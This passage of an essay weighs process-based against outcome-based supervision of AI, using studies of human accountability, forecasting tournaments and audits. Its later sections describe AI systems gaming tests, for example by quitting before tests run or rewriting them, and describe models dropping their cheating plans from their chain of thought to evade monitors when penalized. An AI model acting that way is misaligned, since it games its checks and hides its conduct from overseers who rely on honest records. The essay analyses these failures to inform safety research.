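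Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate version of MONA that counts rewards for a set number of steps ahead, much as an employee might care about next week's meeting but not next year's promotion. In the game, looking further ahead usually improved performance but also made cheating more likely. When the cheat took more steps, because the player needed two or three boxes to block the camera, the system could look further ahead before it began to cheat. Developers would want to set the limit just short of that point, but they can't count the steps in a cheat they haven't thought of, so they would have to guess.

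## What experiments show about people who must justify their methods

A manager who questions an engineer's plan may improve the plan as well as control it. Advocates of process-based supervision say that it likewise leads to better judgements. Psychologists have tested this idea in people by telling some participants that they will have to justify how they reached a judgement and others that only accuracy or results will count.

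### Sunk costs and calibration

Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw published one of the first comparisons in 1992. They studied sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. A company that has spent £3 million on a product nobody buys may spend another £1 million on it to avoid admitting the mistake, when it should consider only whether that £1 million would earn more elsewhere. Sluga reports in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation on accountability, that Simonson and Staw's participants put less additional money into a failing course of action when they expected to answer for their decision process than when they expected to answer for results.

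In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates examined calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who says she is 80% sure of each of 50 answers is well calibrated if about 40 are correct and overconfident if only 30 are. Participants judged other people's attitudes. Those who had to justify their process were better calibrated and more consistent than those who would be judged only on accuracy, but they also made more use of irrelevant information. A well-calibrated AI system would be easier to supervise, because a supervisor could concentrate on answers given with low confidence.

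Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought that outcome accountability gave people a reason to do well but no help in doing it, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. They also suspected that it caused stress, because people cannot fully control results. Nobody tested the second idea for about twenty years. Häusser and colleagues then measured stress and, according to Sluga, found similar levels under outcome and process accountability.

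*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists several other experiments that favour process accountability. In one, by Brtek and Motowidlo, participants watched interviews with managers and judged their potential as leaders. Those accountable for their process paid closer attention and judged more accurately.

Rewarding accuracy can make people less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave participants a student's grades in three courses and asked whether the student had graduated with honours. The researchers told them a simple rule that would be right 70% of the time: guess "honours" if at least two of the grades were As. Participants accountable for accuracy were more likely to abandon the rule in search of something better, and they did worse than people who were not accountable.

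Having to give reasons can also mislead people. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li on the decoy effect, in which an inferior option changes people's choice between two others. For example, an employer may be torn between candidate A, who has more experience, and candidate B, who has better test results. Then candidate C applies, with the same test results as A and slightly less experience, though still more than B. A is at least as good as C on both measures, but B is not. This gives the employer an easy reason to prefer A, but it is no evidence that A is better than B. Participants who had to justify their procedures were swayed by decoys. A grader who rewards clear reasons could teach an AI system the same mistake.

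### A benefit that depends on the task

Most of these tasks suited people who weigh one piece of evidence after another. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested whether that mattered in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. They asked 131 students to predict the popularity of simple mobile phones that differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Some students expected to be interviewed about their strategy, while others expected to be scored on accuracy.

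For half the students, each feature simply added to a phone's popularity. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are 1 when a phone has the more popular version of a feature and 0 when it does not, then, apart from a small random error, popularity was

$$P = 1 + 3c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3$$

For the other students, the researchers transformed that total:

$$Q = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}(P - 4)^2$$

A phone with all three popular features scores 7 under the first rule but only 1 under the second. A phone with just the first feature scores 4 under the first rule and 7 under the second. Under the second rule, each feature raises the popularity of some phones and lowers that of others by the same amount, so no feature is good or bad on average. So a student can do well under this rule by remembering what happened with similar phones, but not by working out what each feature is worth.

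Process accountability improved accuracy on the additive task and made no difference on the other task. A second experiment with 87 students had the same pattern of results. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average error on the additive task was 2.73 for students accountable for outcomes and 2.46, about 10% lower, for those accountable for process. Only students with lower scores on a test of analytical reasoning benefited. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that expecting to explain their methods leads people to look for rules about separate features but does not help them learn from whole examples.

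These results limit the benefit of process accountability but do not show that it does harm. Sluga describes an experiment that suggests it might. Philip Eskenazi gave people puzzles that typically require a sudden insight, such as finding one word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People who had to justify their process did worse than people who were not accountable to anyone. Eskenazi did not include a group accountable for outcomes, so any kind of accountability might have had this effect.

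Process-based supervision of AI may face the same limit. A step such as "this trial was not randomized, so give it less weight" is easy to explain and to grade. But a chess player or a radiologist may recognize a pattern from thousands of earlier cases without being able to say which features mattered. If graders reward explicit reasons, they should expect the most improvement on work whose steps are easy to explain.

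### Attempts to repeat the results

Several later experiments suggest that the early ones overstated the benefit. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as a failure. The researchers copied the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They still found none after they strengthened the accountability instructions and recruited more people.

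The tendency that Simonson and Staw wanted to reduce is also less certain than it once seemed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's 1976 experiment on how personal responsibility leads people to keep investing in a failing project. If participants have little tendency to do this, accountability can't reduce it much.

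Sluga repeated the additive phone task with students from the participant pool that de Langhe and colleagues had used, and one of the original researchers reviewed his materials. Students in the process accountability group again did slightly better, but the difference was about half as large and the statistical evidence was much weaker. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, so the advantage that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found did not appear on this task. When Sluga tested the students afterwards, the process group knew more about which features mattered. This is relevant to the claim that process supervision makes work easier to check, since people who can state what they relied on give a supervisor something to examine.

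Having to justify judgements produced no benefit in an experiment with a different design. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) asked 144 people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Everyone made 250 judgements with feedback. One group had to justify 20 of them, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to make the same estimate. Participants had a better chance of winning a €50 voucher if another person could closely match their estimates from their descriptions. A second group only said how much each feature had contributed, and a third did neither.

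Having to justify their judgements neither pushed people towards rules nor made them less accurate, though the researchers had expected both because the features interacted. On new bugs, the average errors were 6.2, 5.7 and 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 50, and the data were five to six times more likely if the three groups did not really differ than if they did. About half of the people who had to justify their judgements relied on rules, compared with 44% of those who did neither task. In a second experiment, 110 people did an additive task of the kind on which de Langhe and colleagues had found a benefit. Justifying did not help there either. The average error was 6.2 for people who justified their judgements and 5.8 for those who did not. The only effect was that people became less confident about a judgement just after justifying it.

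Participants in all of these groups also earned money for accurate estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore tested the effect of requiring justification from people already paid for accuracy, while de Langhe and colleagues compared having to justify a judgement with being judged on its accuracy. The Hoffmann experiment is closer to the question facing a developer who already trains a system on correct answers and wants to know whether adding step scores will make it more accurate.

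Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, tested both kinds of accountability in two experiments. Here too, neither kind affected loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Sluga describes independent replications in this field as "virtually nonexistent", so a few failures make up a large share of the attempts. Together, the experiments suggest that process accountability sometimes improves judgement a little, mainly on tasks with rules that people can state, but not reliably enough to support a general claim.

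### What the participants did not know

Patil and colleagues raise two further problems, which would remain even if every experiment had replicated. First, most participants accountable for process did not know which methods their judges considered good, whereas those accountable for outcomes usually knew the standard, such as agreement with a statistical model or a panel of experts.

People can think harder when they must justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. In early experiments, Philip Tetlock asked participants for their positions on controversial social issues and told them they would have to justify their answers. Participants who knew the listener's views shifted towards them, while the private notes of those who didn't showed them considering more sides of the issue. Someone who can't tell what will please a listener has to look for reasons that almost anyone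 would accept.

Employees usually know what the people judging them want, such as the format a supervisor likes or the arguments a department respects. *Do the Right Thing* gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff tend to favour their supervisors' quantitative style, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgement. When managers from such groups have to justify themselves, each may defend their own group's way of deciding. Requiring justification can then make agreement harder without improving the decision.

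Patil and colleagues warn that under a known standard, people may follow a poor method because it is easy to defend. Sluga cites later work by Patil and others in which this happened. When the approved method did not suit the task, people accountable for process did worse than people accountable for outcomes.

A model trained on graders' scores is more like the employee than the laboratory participant, because it learns from its scores what the graders like. An analyst might get a few dozen reviews in a year, while a model may get many thousands of scores, including scores for small differences in wording that no analyst would test. Small models that learned to pad their reasoning with unnecessary steps had in effect learned a preference of their graders. The careful thinking that Tetlock saw in people who did not know their judge is therefore weak support for training a system on graders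 whose tastes it can learn.

Developers could make the standard harder to learn by changing graders often, or by choosing graders who disagree about style but can all recognize a sound argument. This should help with individual graders' quirks, but it would not help with mistakes they all share, such as trusting a confident tone.

The second problem is that the process conditions may have signalled more respect. Participants accountable for process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests the researchers valued their views. Many participants accountable for outcomes expected only a cash bonus. Patil and colleagues note that small changes in wording might matter, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". People who feel respected may try harder, whatever they have to answer for. In other studies, close monitoring that signalled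 distrust made participants less creative and less trustworthy.

Respect has no obvious counterpart in training. A score changes a model in the same way whether the grader admires or distrusts the model. If respect explains part of the benefit seen in people, advocates cannot expect to get that part from scoring a model's steps.

Sluga is less troubled by the artificial conditions. He argues that if a laboratory arrangement works, organizations may want to copy it even though it differs from ordinary working life. AI developers can copy such arrangements more freely than employers can. For instance, they could have a different stranger judge every piece of a system's work, whereas an employee would soon find out who her judges were.

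### From tight to loose

"Process accountability" covers very different demands. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, describe a range from tight to loose. At the tight end, an organization specifies each step of a job, as on an assembly line. In the middle, people use their own judgement to apply general guidelines, similar to the advice given to trainee doctors and intelligence analysts. At the loose end, people know only that someone will judge their explanation, which is what most laboratory participants were told.

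AI arrangements vary in the same way.

| Version | What a person knows in advance | A similar AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Each step to take | Elicit's agent writes a plan, and software carries out every step of it |
| Intermediate | General guidelines to apply with judgement | Graders give points for meeting broad criteria, such as explaining a diagnosis |
| Loose | Only that someone will judge the explanation | Karnofsky's auditors approve whatever looks good to them |

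The comparison is least exact in the last row, because a loose standard tends to tighten during training. An auditor may have no written rules, but if she always approves plans that mention a budget, the system will learn to mention one. Developers who choose loose supervision so that a system can find its own methods may end up with a rule that nobody wrote or examined.

The position on this range also affects how easily people can check the work. Anyone can see whether a worker skipped a step on a fixed list, but judging a free explanation takes expertise. A fixed list is a poor guide when conditions change, though, because the people who wrote it cannot have foreseen everything that might matter. Chang and colleagues chose the intermediate version for a much larger experiment than any of those above.

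### A forecasting tournament that lasted ten months

From August 2014 to June 2015, Chang and colleagues had 1,850 people predict world events in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities, which they could justify in writing and revise until the question closed. Some worked alone and others in teams.

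Everyone first received the same 90 minutes of training, which taught them, for instance, to ask how often similar events had happened, to update for new information and to learn from their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group answered only for accuracy, and the process group only for the quality of their method. In the hybrid group, accuracy and method each counted for half.

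Process scores ran from 0 to 100 and had two equal parts:

- The researchers calculated the first part from behaviour that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament. For people working alone, this meant how often they updated forecasts, how many links they put in their justifications, how many news stories they opened, and how many analytical comments they wrote. Forecasters knew the general approach but not the exact measures.
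- Other trained forecasters supplied the second part by rating each comment from 1 to 5. They considered how useful it was for their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each justification, without seeing its author's name or forecast.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a missile test will happen and 30% that it will not. If the test happens, the score is

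$$(0.7 - 1)^2 + (0.3 - 0)^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$$

If it does not happen, the score is

$$(0.7 - 0)^2 + (0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98$$

Someone who always says 50% gets 0.5 on every question with two possible answers. The rule rewards honesty because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging each group's forecasts and scoring the average. The last column of the table gives the constant forecast that would earn each score on questions with two answers.

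| Accountability | Brier score | Same as always giving the correct answer a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |

The outcome group was therefore the most accurate, by a modest margin. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually. People in the process group scored 0.018 worse on average than people in the outcome group, and on another measure of accuracy the difference was not statistically significant. People in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

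Individuals in the process and outcome groups did equally well on early questions, but the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. Most of the earlier research consists of single-session experiments, which could not have shown this. Chang and colleagues think that people who must answer for their results keep trying new strategies and learn which ones work, while people who must justify their methods are more likely to stay with the guidelines.

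Their process scores had some evidence behind them, which makes the result more troubling for advocates. The training had improved accuracy in earlier years, and in all three groups, people who reported using its guidelines more often made better forecasts. The process group had the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines and followed them more diligently than the outcome group, yet its forecasts were worse.

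One possible explanation is that good forecasters open many news stories because they want to know something, while people who open stories to earn a higher score learn less from them. The experiment did not test this explanation, but a similar risk is familiar in AI training. If researchers find that correct solutions usually include a check of the answer and reward a model for checking, the model could learn to write sentences that look like checks without finding any more errors.

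Another explanation is that the groups received different feedback. People in the outcome group learned their accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, while people in the process group received one process score a month. The process group could see how events turned out but got a detailed account of their accuracy only after the season ended. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent or more specific advice on methods might have helped the process group.

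A comparison group that was not accountable for anything did much worse, scoring 0.411. But its members were not randomly assigned from the main experiment. They had joined through media coverage, faced fewer entry requirements, and received no training or feedback. Training probably does not explain the gap, because a separate group of untrained forecasters accountable for outcomes did about as well as the trained outcome group. The other differences might explain it, so the comparison is weak evidence that accountability itself improved the forecasts.

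Chang and colleagues had one chance to design each kind of accountability, and they do not claim to have tried every reasonable version. The tournament also suited people who learn from results, since it offered regular feedback and more than 130 questions with definite answers. Ought recommends process-based systems for forecasts over decades, where no such feedback exists, so a developer who uses them there does not give up the advantage that the outcome group had in the tournament.

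### Explanations that helped other people

The process group did better at sharing knowledge. Chang and colleagues showed forecasters' comments to people outside the three groups and recorded whether these readers changed their own forecasts. Readers did so after 10.6% of readings of comments from the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all three groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate.

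Out of 1,000 readings, comments from the process group would lead to about 106 changed forecasts and comments from the outcome group to about 82. If 85% of the changes help in each case, the process group's comments would improve about 90 forecasts and the outcome group's about 70. Process accountability made comments more persuasive, but the average improvement per change was about the same for both groups.

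This is the best evidence in these experiments that process supervision makes work easier to use and check. Readers had to understand a comment well enough to act on it, and the researchers could tell whether acting on it helped. The evidence also shows that process supervision can make work easier to use and check without improving judgement, because the same people explained themselves more persuasively but forecast less accurately.

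Still, a comment can persuade a reader without helping her find an error. Readers' ratings made up part of the forecasters' process scores, so forecasters had a reason to write convincingly. This did little harm in the tournament, since most of the changes were improvements. An AI system could write far more comments than any forecaster and learn from every rating, and it might become persuasive faster than it became accurate. A developer would therefore want to know how often the system's explanations lead readers to reject wrong answers, as well as to accept right ones.

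Forecasters under hybrid accountability were almost as accurate as the outcome group, and their comments were almost as persuasive as the process group's. That supports Ought's expectation that practical systems will mix the two kinds of supervision, at least where some results are available. Patil and colleagues had warned that mixed systems can fail because people concentrate on one goal and neglect the other. Chang and colleagues did not find this problem in the tournament, where they weighted process and outcome equally, but they did not test other weightings.

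### Experiments that could test the claim about cheating

None of the experiments whose results are described above tests whether process accountability removes incentives to cheat. Participants who predicted a phone's popularity could not then change it, and forecasters could hardly cause or prevent a missile test. Sluga's list of comparisons includes one by Pitesa and Thau on self-serving decisions, in which people can gain by exposing others to risk. Such decisions are closer to cheating, but they differ from tampering with the measure of one's own success.

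Experimenters could give people that opportunity in a simulated clinic, which participants would run for several weeks. Some would answer for patients' recovery and others for the quality of each treatment decision. Participants could improve the recorded results by turning away the sickest patients or editing follow-up records. To address the objections of Patil and colleagues, the researchers would give both groups equally respectful instructions and equally frequent feedback, and would tell only half of those answering for their decisions what the judges were looking for.

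AI developers can run a cleaner version, because they can train several copies of one model from the same starting point. One copy would learn from final results, another from graders who score each step before seeing what follows, and a third from both. The developers would measure accuracy on tests that none of the copies had trained on. They would measure how easy the work is to check by planting errors in the copies' solutions and having independent readers look for them. They would also give every copy two ways to cheat, one that works only by corrupting a later measurement and one that makes the current step look better than it is.

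The MONA experiments at Google DeepMind did part of this for the first kind of cheating, on small tasks. Advocates who say that process supervision removes the incentive to cheat also need results on the second kind.

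## Whether a good record shows how the work was done

Supervisors who judge people by their methods seldom watch them work. They usually read a record, such as a case file, a checklist or a written justification, and the person who wrote it knew they would read it. For an AI model, the record is often its chain of thought. Process supervision works only if these records are accurate enough to reveal serious faults. Sociologists have long doubted that records in organizations are that accurate, and AI laboratories have found that training can make a model's record less accurate.

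### How rules and records drift from the work

The sociologist Robert Merton gave an early account of the problem in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Sociological Theory*. An organization needs reliable officials, so it trains them to follow rules closely and rewards them for doing so. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, and keep following them in cases the rule-makers did not foresee. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of residence in the United States by going to Antarctica with Byrd's expedition.

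Balchen's file was accurate, and the officials had followed the procedure. Merton, summarizing Weber, noted that general rules require officials to sort each person into a category. Balchen belonged in the category of applicants who had left the country. A supervisor who checked only whether the officials had applied the rule would have approved their decision.

Other records don't describe the work at all. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures help. These procedures often conflict with what staff need to do on a particular day, so organizations separate them from the actual work, which is known as decoupling. A school may check carefully that a teacher has the right certificate but rarely look at what she teaches. Managers avoid looking closely because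 they might find something embarrassing, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan didn't regard decoupling as simple fraud, since it lets people do useful work while the organization keeps public support.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in his 1997 book *The Audit Society* that even outside auditors often fail to examine the work itself closely. They cannot examine everything, so they examine the organization's system for checking itself. They might ask whether a university department has a procedure for reviewing its courses without sitting in on a lecture. The department then produces the documents that auditors need. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The department might hand the audit to an administrator and carry on as before, or its lecturers might start spending their time on whatever auditors can check.

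In 2012, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In one, an organization adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In the other, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. They argued that the second kind was becoming more common because outside monitoring makes it harder to ignore a policy. If so, closer inspection may get people to follow a procedure without doing more to achieve its purpose.

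All of these failures could happen in a restaurant kitchen where staff have to write down the fridge's temperature at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. The table pairs each with a similar failure in an AI system.

| Failure | In the kitchen | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The rule replaces the goal | A cook notices at 1 pm that the fridge is warm, but waits for the 4 pm reading | A model that already has the answer keeps searching because graders reward each search |
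| Practice differs from policy | A cook invents all three readings at closing time | A model takes its answer from a hint, then writes a calculation that leads to it |
| Auditors check the paperwork | An inspector confirms that a manager signed every page | A reviewer confirms that the reasoning includes a paragraph of checks |
| People follow the policy but miss the goal | The readings are honest and the fridge is cold, but unwashed lettuce makes customers ill | A model carefully follows an approved method that doesn't suit the problem |

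An inspector who arrives at noon with her own thermometer can catch invented readings in the fridge log. But she won't learn about the lettuce from the log, even if every reading in it is real, so somebody has to notice that customers are ill. Likewise, better records of how the process group in the forecasting tournament worked would not have revealed that the group was less accurate.

### Inspectors who measured for themselves

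Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how far a record can depart from the facts. Each industrial plant there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had engineers repeat the measurements, and published the results in 2013. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true figure was 59%, so at least 52% of plants were breaking the limit with a clean report.

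The economists also tested a remedy in a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. Later they paid auditors more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and these plants then reduced their pollution. Inspection changed how the plants operated only after auditors stopped depending on them for income.

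Benjamin Olken, another economist, tested the threat of an audit in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken arranged for some, chosen at random, to learn before construction began that an audit was certain. To measure theft, he had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate what the materials and labour should have cost, rather than relying on the accounts. In his 2007 paper, Olken reported that the share of spending the engineers could not account for was about eight percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit. Officials in those villages also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which is harder for an auditor to punish.

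In both experiments, the researchers compared the record with something its author had not written. AI developers can often do the same easily. If an AI research assistant reports that it analysed 100 papers, software can count how many files it opened. This check uses a result, but the result comes from one small step and is available immediately, so the check suits process supervision well. A model's statement that it preferred one study to another because of the sample size is harder to check this way.

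### Why managers judge people they distrust by results

In *Accountability and Ideology*, Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) asked working managers in two studies how they would hold various employees accountable. As Patil and colleagues describe the results, managers who favoured outcome accountability tended to suspect that employees would take advantage when nobody was looking. Managers often assumed that results were harder to fake than methods. Sceptics call it "cosmetic compliance" when a personnel officer pretends to follow fair hiring rules, or a school pretends to use the best teaching practices, while nothing improves for applicants or pupils.

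Advocates of process supervision recommend it partly because advanced AI systems may be untrustworthy, but the managers tended to reserve process accountability for people they trusted. If the managers were right that bad actors can fake methods more easily than results, process supervision is poorly suited to an AI system that might deceive its supervisors.

One reply is that the studies recorded preferences, which followed politics. Conservative managers generally preferred outcome accountability and liberal managers preferred process accountability, and the split was wider for public schools. But the two sides switched when the question was whether companies were promoting enough members of minorities, with liberals wanting to judge personnel managers by the number promoted and conservatives by the effort the managers made.

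Evidence of cheating didn't settle the disagreement either. When managers read that teachers under outcome accountability had secretly adjusted pupils' test scores, liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers by their methods, while conservatives mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues conclude that people can learn little from such debates about which system works. But liberal and conservative managers agreed when they had clear evidence about how trustworthy employees were and how closely effort led to success. This suggests that people find distrust a persuasive reason whatever their politics, even if it doesn't prove them right.

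The teachers' case also supports the better reply that people can fake results too. Merton's 1938 essay *Social Structure and Anomie* had described both this failure and the one he later found in bureaucracies. A group may care so much about a goal that its members will use any effective means to reach it, or so much about the approved means that they forget the goal. An AI system that rewrites the tests for its own program is an example of the first. Such behaviour may be getting rarer, at least in commercial models, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That somewhat weakens the case against judging work by its outcomes, but models that cheat less often may still cheat when more is at stake.

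Outcome accountability also protects a supervisor only if she can wait for the result and recover if it is bad. A company can judge a salesman it distrusts by his quarterly sales and dismiss him if they are poor. A laboratory can retrain an AI system that has published a dangerous recipe, but it cannot withdraw the recipe from everyone who copied it. Supervisors have to judge actions like this before the system takes them, even if they would rather judge a distrusted system by results. I expect many of the managers would accept this, because they were choosing how to evaluate teachers and personnel officers, whose mistakes an employer can usually recover from.

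An employer cannot record everything an employee does, so a personnel officer can claim to have followed a procedure that he ignored. AI developers, however, can record every command an agent runs, every file it changes and every word it writes. If software outside the agent's control keeps the log, developers can check whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. This largely answers the managers' worry about faked actions, but not the worry about faked reasons, because a model may not write down everything that influenced it.

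### What a complete log leaves out

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from AI laboratories, universities and government, gives two reasons why a model's chain of thought may expose bad behaviour. The model may tend to think out loud, or it may be unable to do the task without doing so.

The second reason comes from the design of most language models. Information passes upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text, and it can return to the lower layers only through the text already written. Suppose a model can carry out at most 100 successive operations per piece of text, and a problem needs 1,000 operations that each depend on the one before. The model then needs at least

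$$\frac{1{,}000}{100} = 10$$

passes, so it has to hand on intermediate results through its writing at least nine times. A plan to sabotage a project without being noticed may need that much thinking, in which case some of it has to appear in the log.

Korbak and colleagues caution that the text a model needs for its reasoning might be harmless, while the incriminating part is short enough to stay hidden. Deciding to skip a test, for example, takes very little thought. They also note that a model could give words private meanings, although models trained on human writing normally use them as people do. And some harmful actions, they add, may need no extended reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work.

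*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a supervisor would need to reach the same answer. "I compared the two trials and the second is more reliable" is legible but has poor coverage because it leaves out the comparison. The neat files that Power's auditors receive can have the same fault.

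New designs may weaken the argument from necessity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. In the example above, a model that could perform 1,000 operations before writing anything would not need to write down intermediate results. Developers could still log everything the model wrote, but the log would cover less of its work.

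### Reading the reasoning and rewarding it

An incomplete record may still be very useful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A model they were training to write code had learned to pass tests without solving the problems, for instance by making a program quit before the tests ran. A weaker model asked to look for such cheating caught 95% of cases when it could read the coding model's chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The coding model often stated its plan openly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

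Baker and colleagues then used the weaker model's judgments in training, so that the coding model lost reward whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this pressure helped. With more, the coding model kept cheating but avoided the penalty by leaving its intention out of its reasoning, and the weaker model could no longer catch it.

Google found the same effect by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

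The table converts these percentages to counts, which are easier to compare. It starts from 100 shortcuts and assumes that the total rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A supervisor counting suspicious words would have thought training was removing the problem, even though unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

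The damage was milder than in OpenAI's experiment. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading. OpenAI had penalized the reasoning deliberately and for long enough to see what happened under heavy pressure. Together the results suggest that a record becomes less informative gradually, and that a developer may not notice until much of the information is gone.

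Both results concern rewarding the record. A supervisor can also read a model's reasoning to block an action or to decide which work to inspect, without using her verdict in training. The model then gains nothing by writing to please her. Human organizations find it difficult to separate reading from rewarding, because employees know that when their manager next reviews their pay, she will remember what she read. A developer can enforce the separation by keeping the reasoning away from whatever calculates the reward.

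This is a particular problem for process supervision in which graders score each line of a model's chain of thought, as in the mathematics experiments at DeepMind and OpenAI, because they are rewarding the same record that they would later want to trust. It may matter little in mathematics, where a proof is good if its written steps are valid, whatever the model was thinking. It matters more if people want the steps to reveal the model's motives.

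Karnofsky's arrangement and MONA are less exposed to this problem because the overseer can score a proposed action without scoring the thinking behind it. Ought's approach avoids part of the problem by having a program pass one component's written answer to the next. That answer is an input to the later work, whereas a justification may have no effect on anything.

Training can distort a model's reasoning even when the reward leaves the reasoning out. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning. They declined to recommend that companies show users the full chain of thought because, although users would spot problems, companies might then come under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe. The organizations Meyer and Rowan described faced much the same pressure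 from outsiders. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another reason a chain of thought can become harder to monitor.

### Could developers reward honesty directly?

Some researchers hope to use training to make records more honest. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes adding something to a prompt that might sway the model towards a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours option B. One check uses only the final answer, to determine whether it is B. A separate check uses only the reasoning, to determine whether it openly cites the note as a reason for choosing B. The reward depends on both.

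| | Reasoning cites the note and commits to B | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is B | +4 | −2 |
| Final answer is not B | −2 | 0 |

A model that follows the note scores six points higher if it admits this than if it doesn't, and a model that ignores the note scores two points lower if it falsely claims to have followed it. This is a sensible way to discourage concealment. But under these scores alone, the model earns four points for giving in to the professor and admitting it, and none for thinking independently. Developers would need some other reward to keep it from becoming more suggestible. They also have to know what might have swayed the model, which they do here only because they put it in the prompt.

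*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that rewarding a model directly on a monitor's verdicts can bring limited improvements, or ones that help only that monitor. It instead trains models to make their reasoning more informative about their final answers, using a statistical measure of how much one reveals about the other. This training involves no monitor, so it doesn't tailor the reasoning to a particular one. The aim is to restore reasoning that earlier training has made less useful.

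Korbak and colleagues do not entirely rule out grading a model's reasoning. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some kinds of process supervision could greatly improve a model's behaviour by changing how it reasons. If so, a developer might reasonably accept a slightly less informative record of that reasoning. This is the strongest position left to advocates of grading a chain of thought, but it gives up some of the transparency that made process supervision attractive.

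### When laboratories broke their own rule

OpenAI responded to Baker's results with a policy against grading its models' reasoning during training. Anthropic had also meant to keep reasoning out of its rewards. Both laboratories then failed to keep it out.

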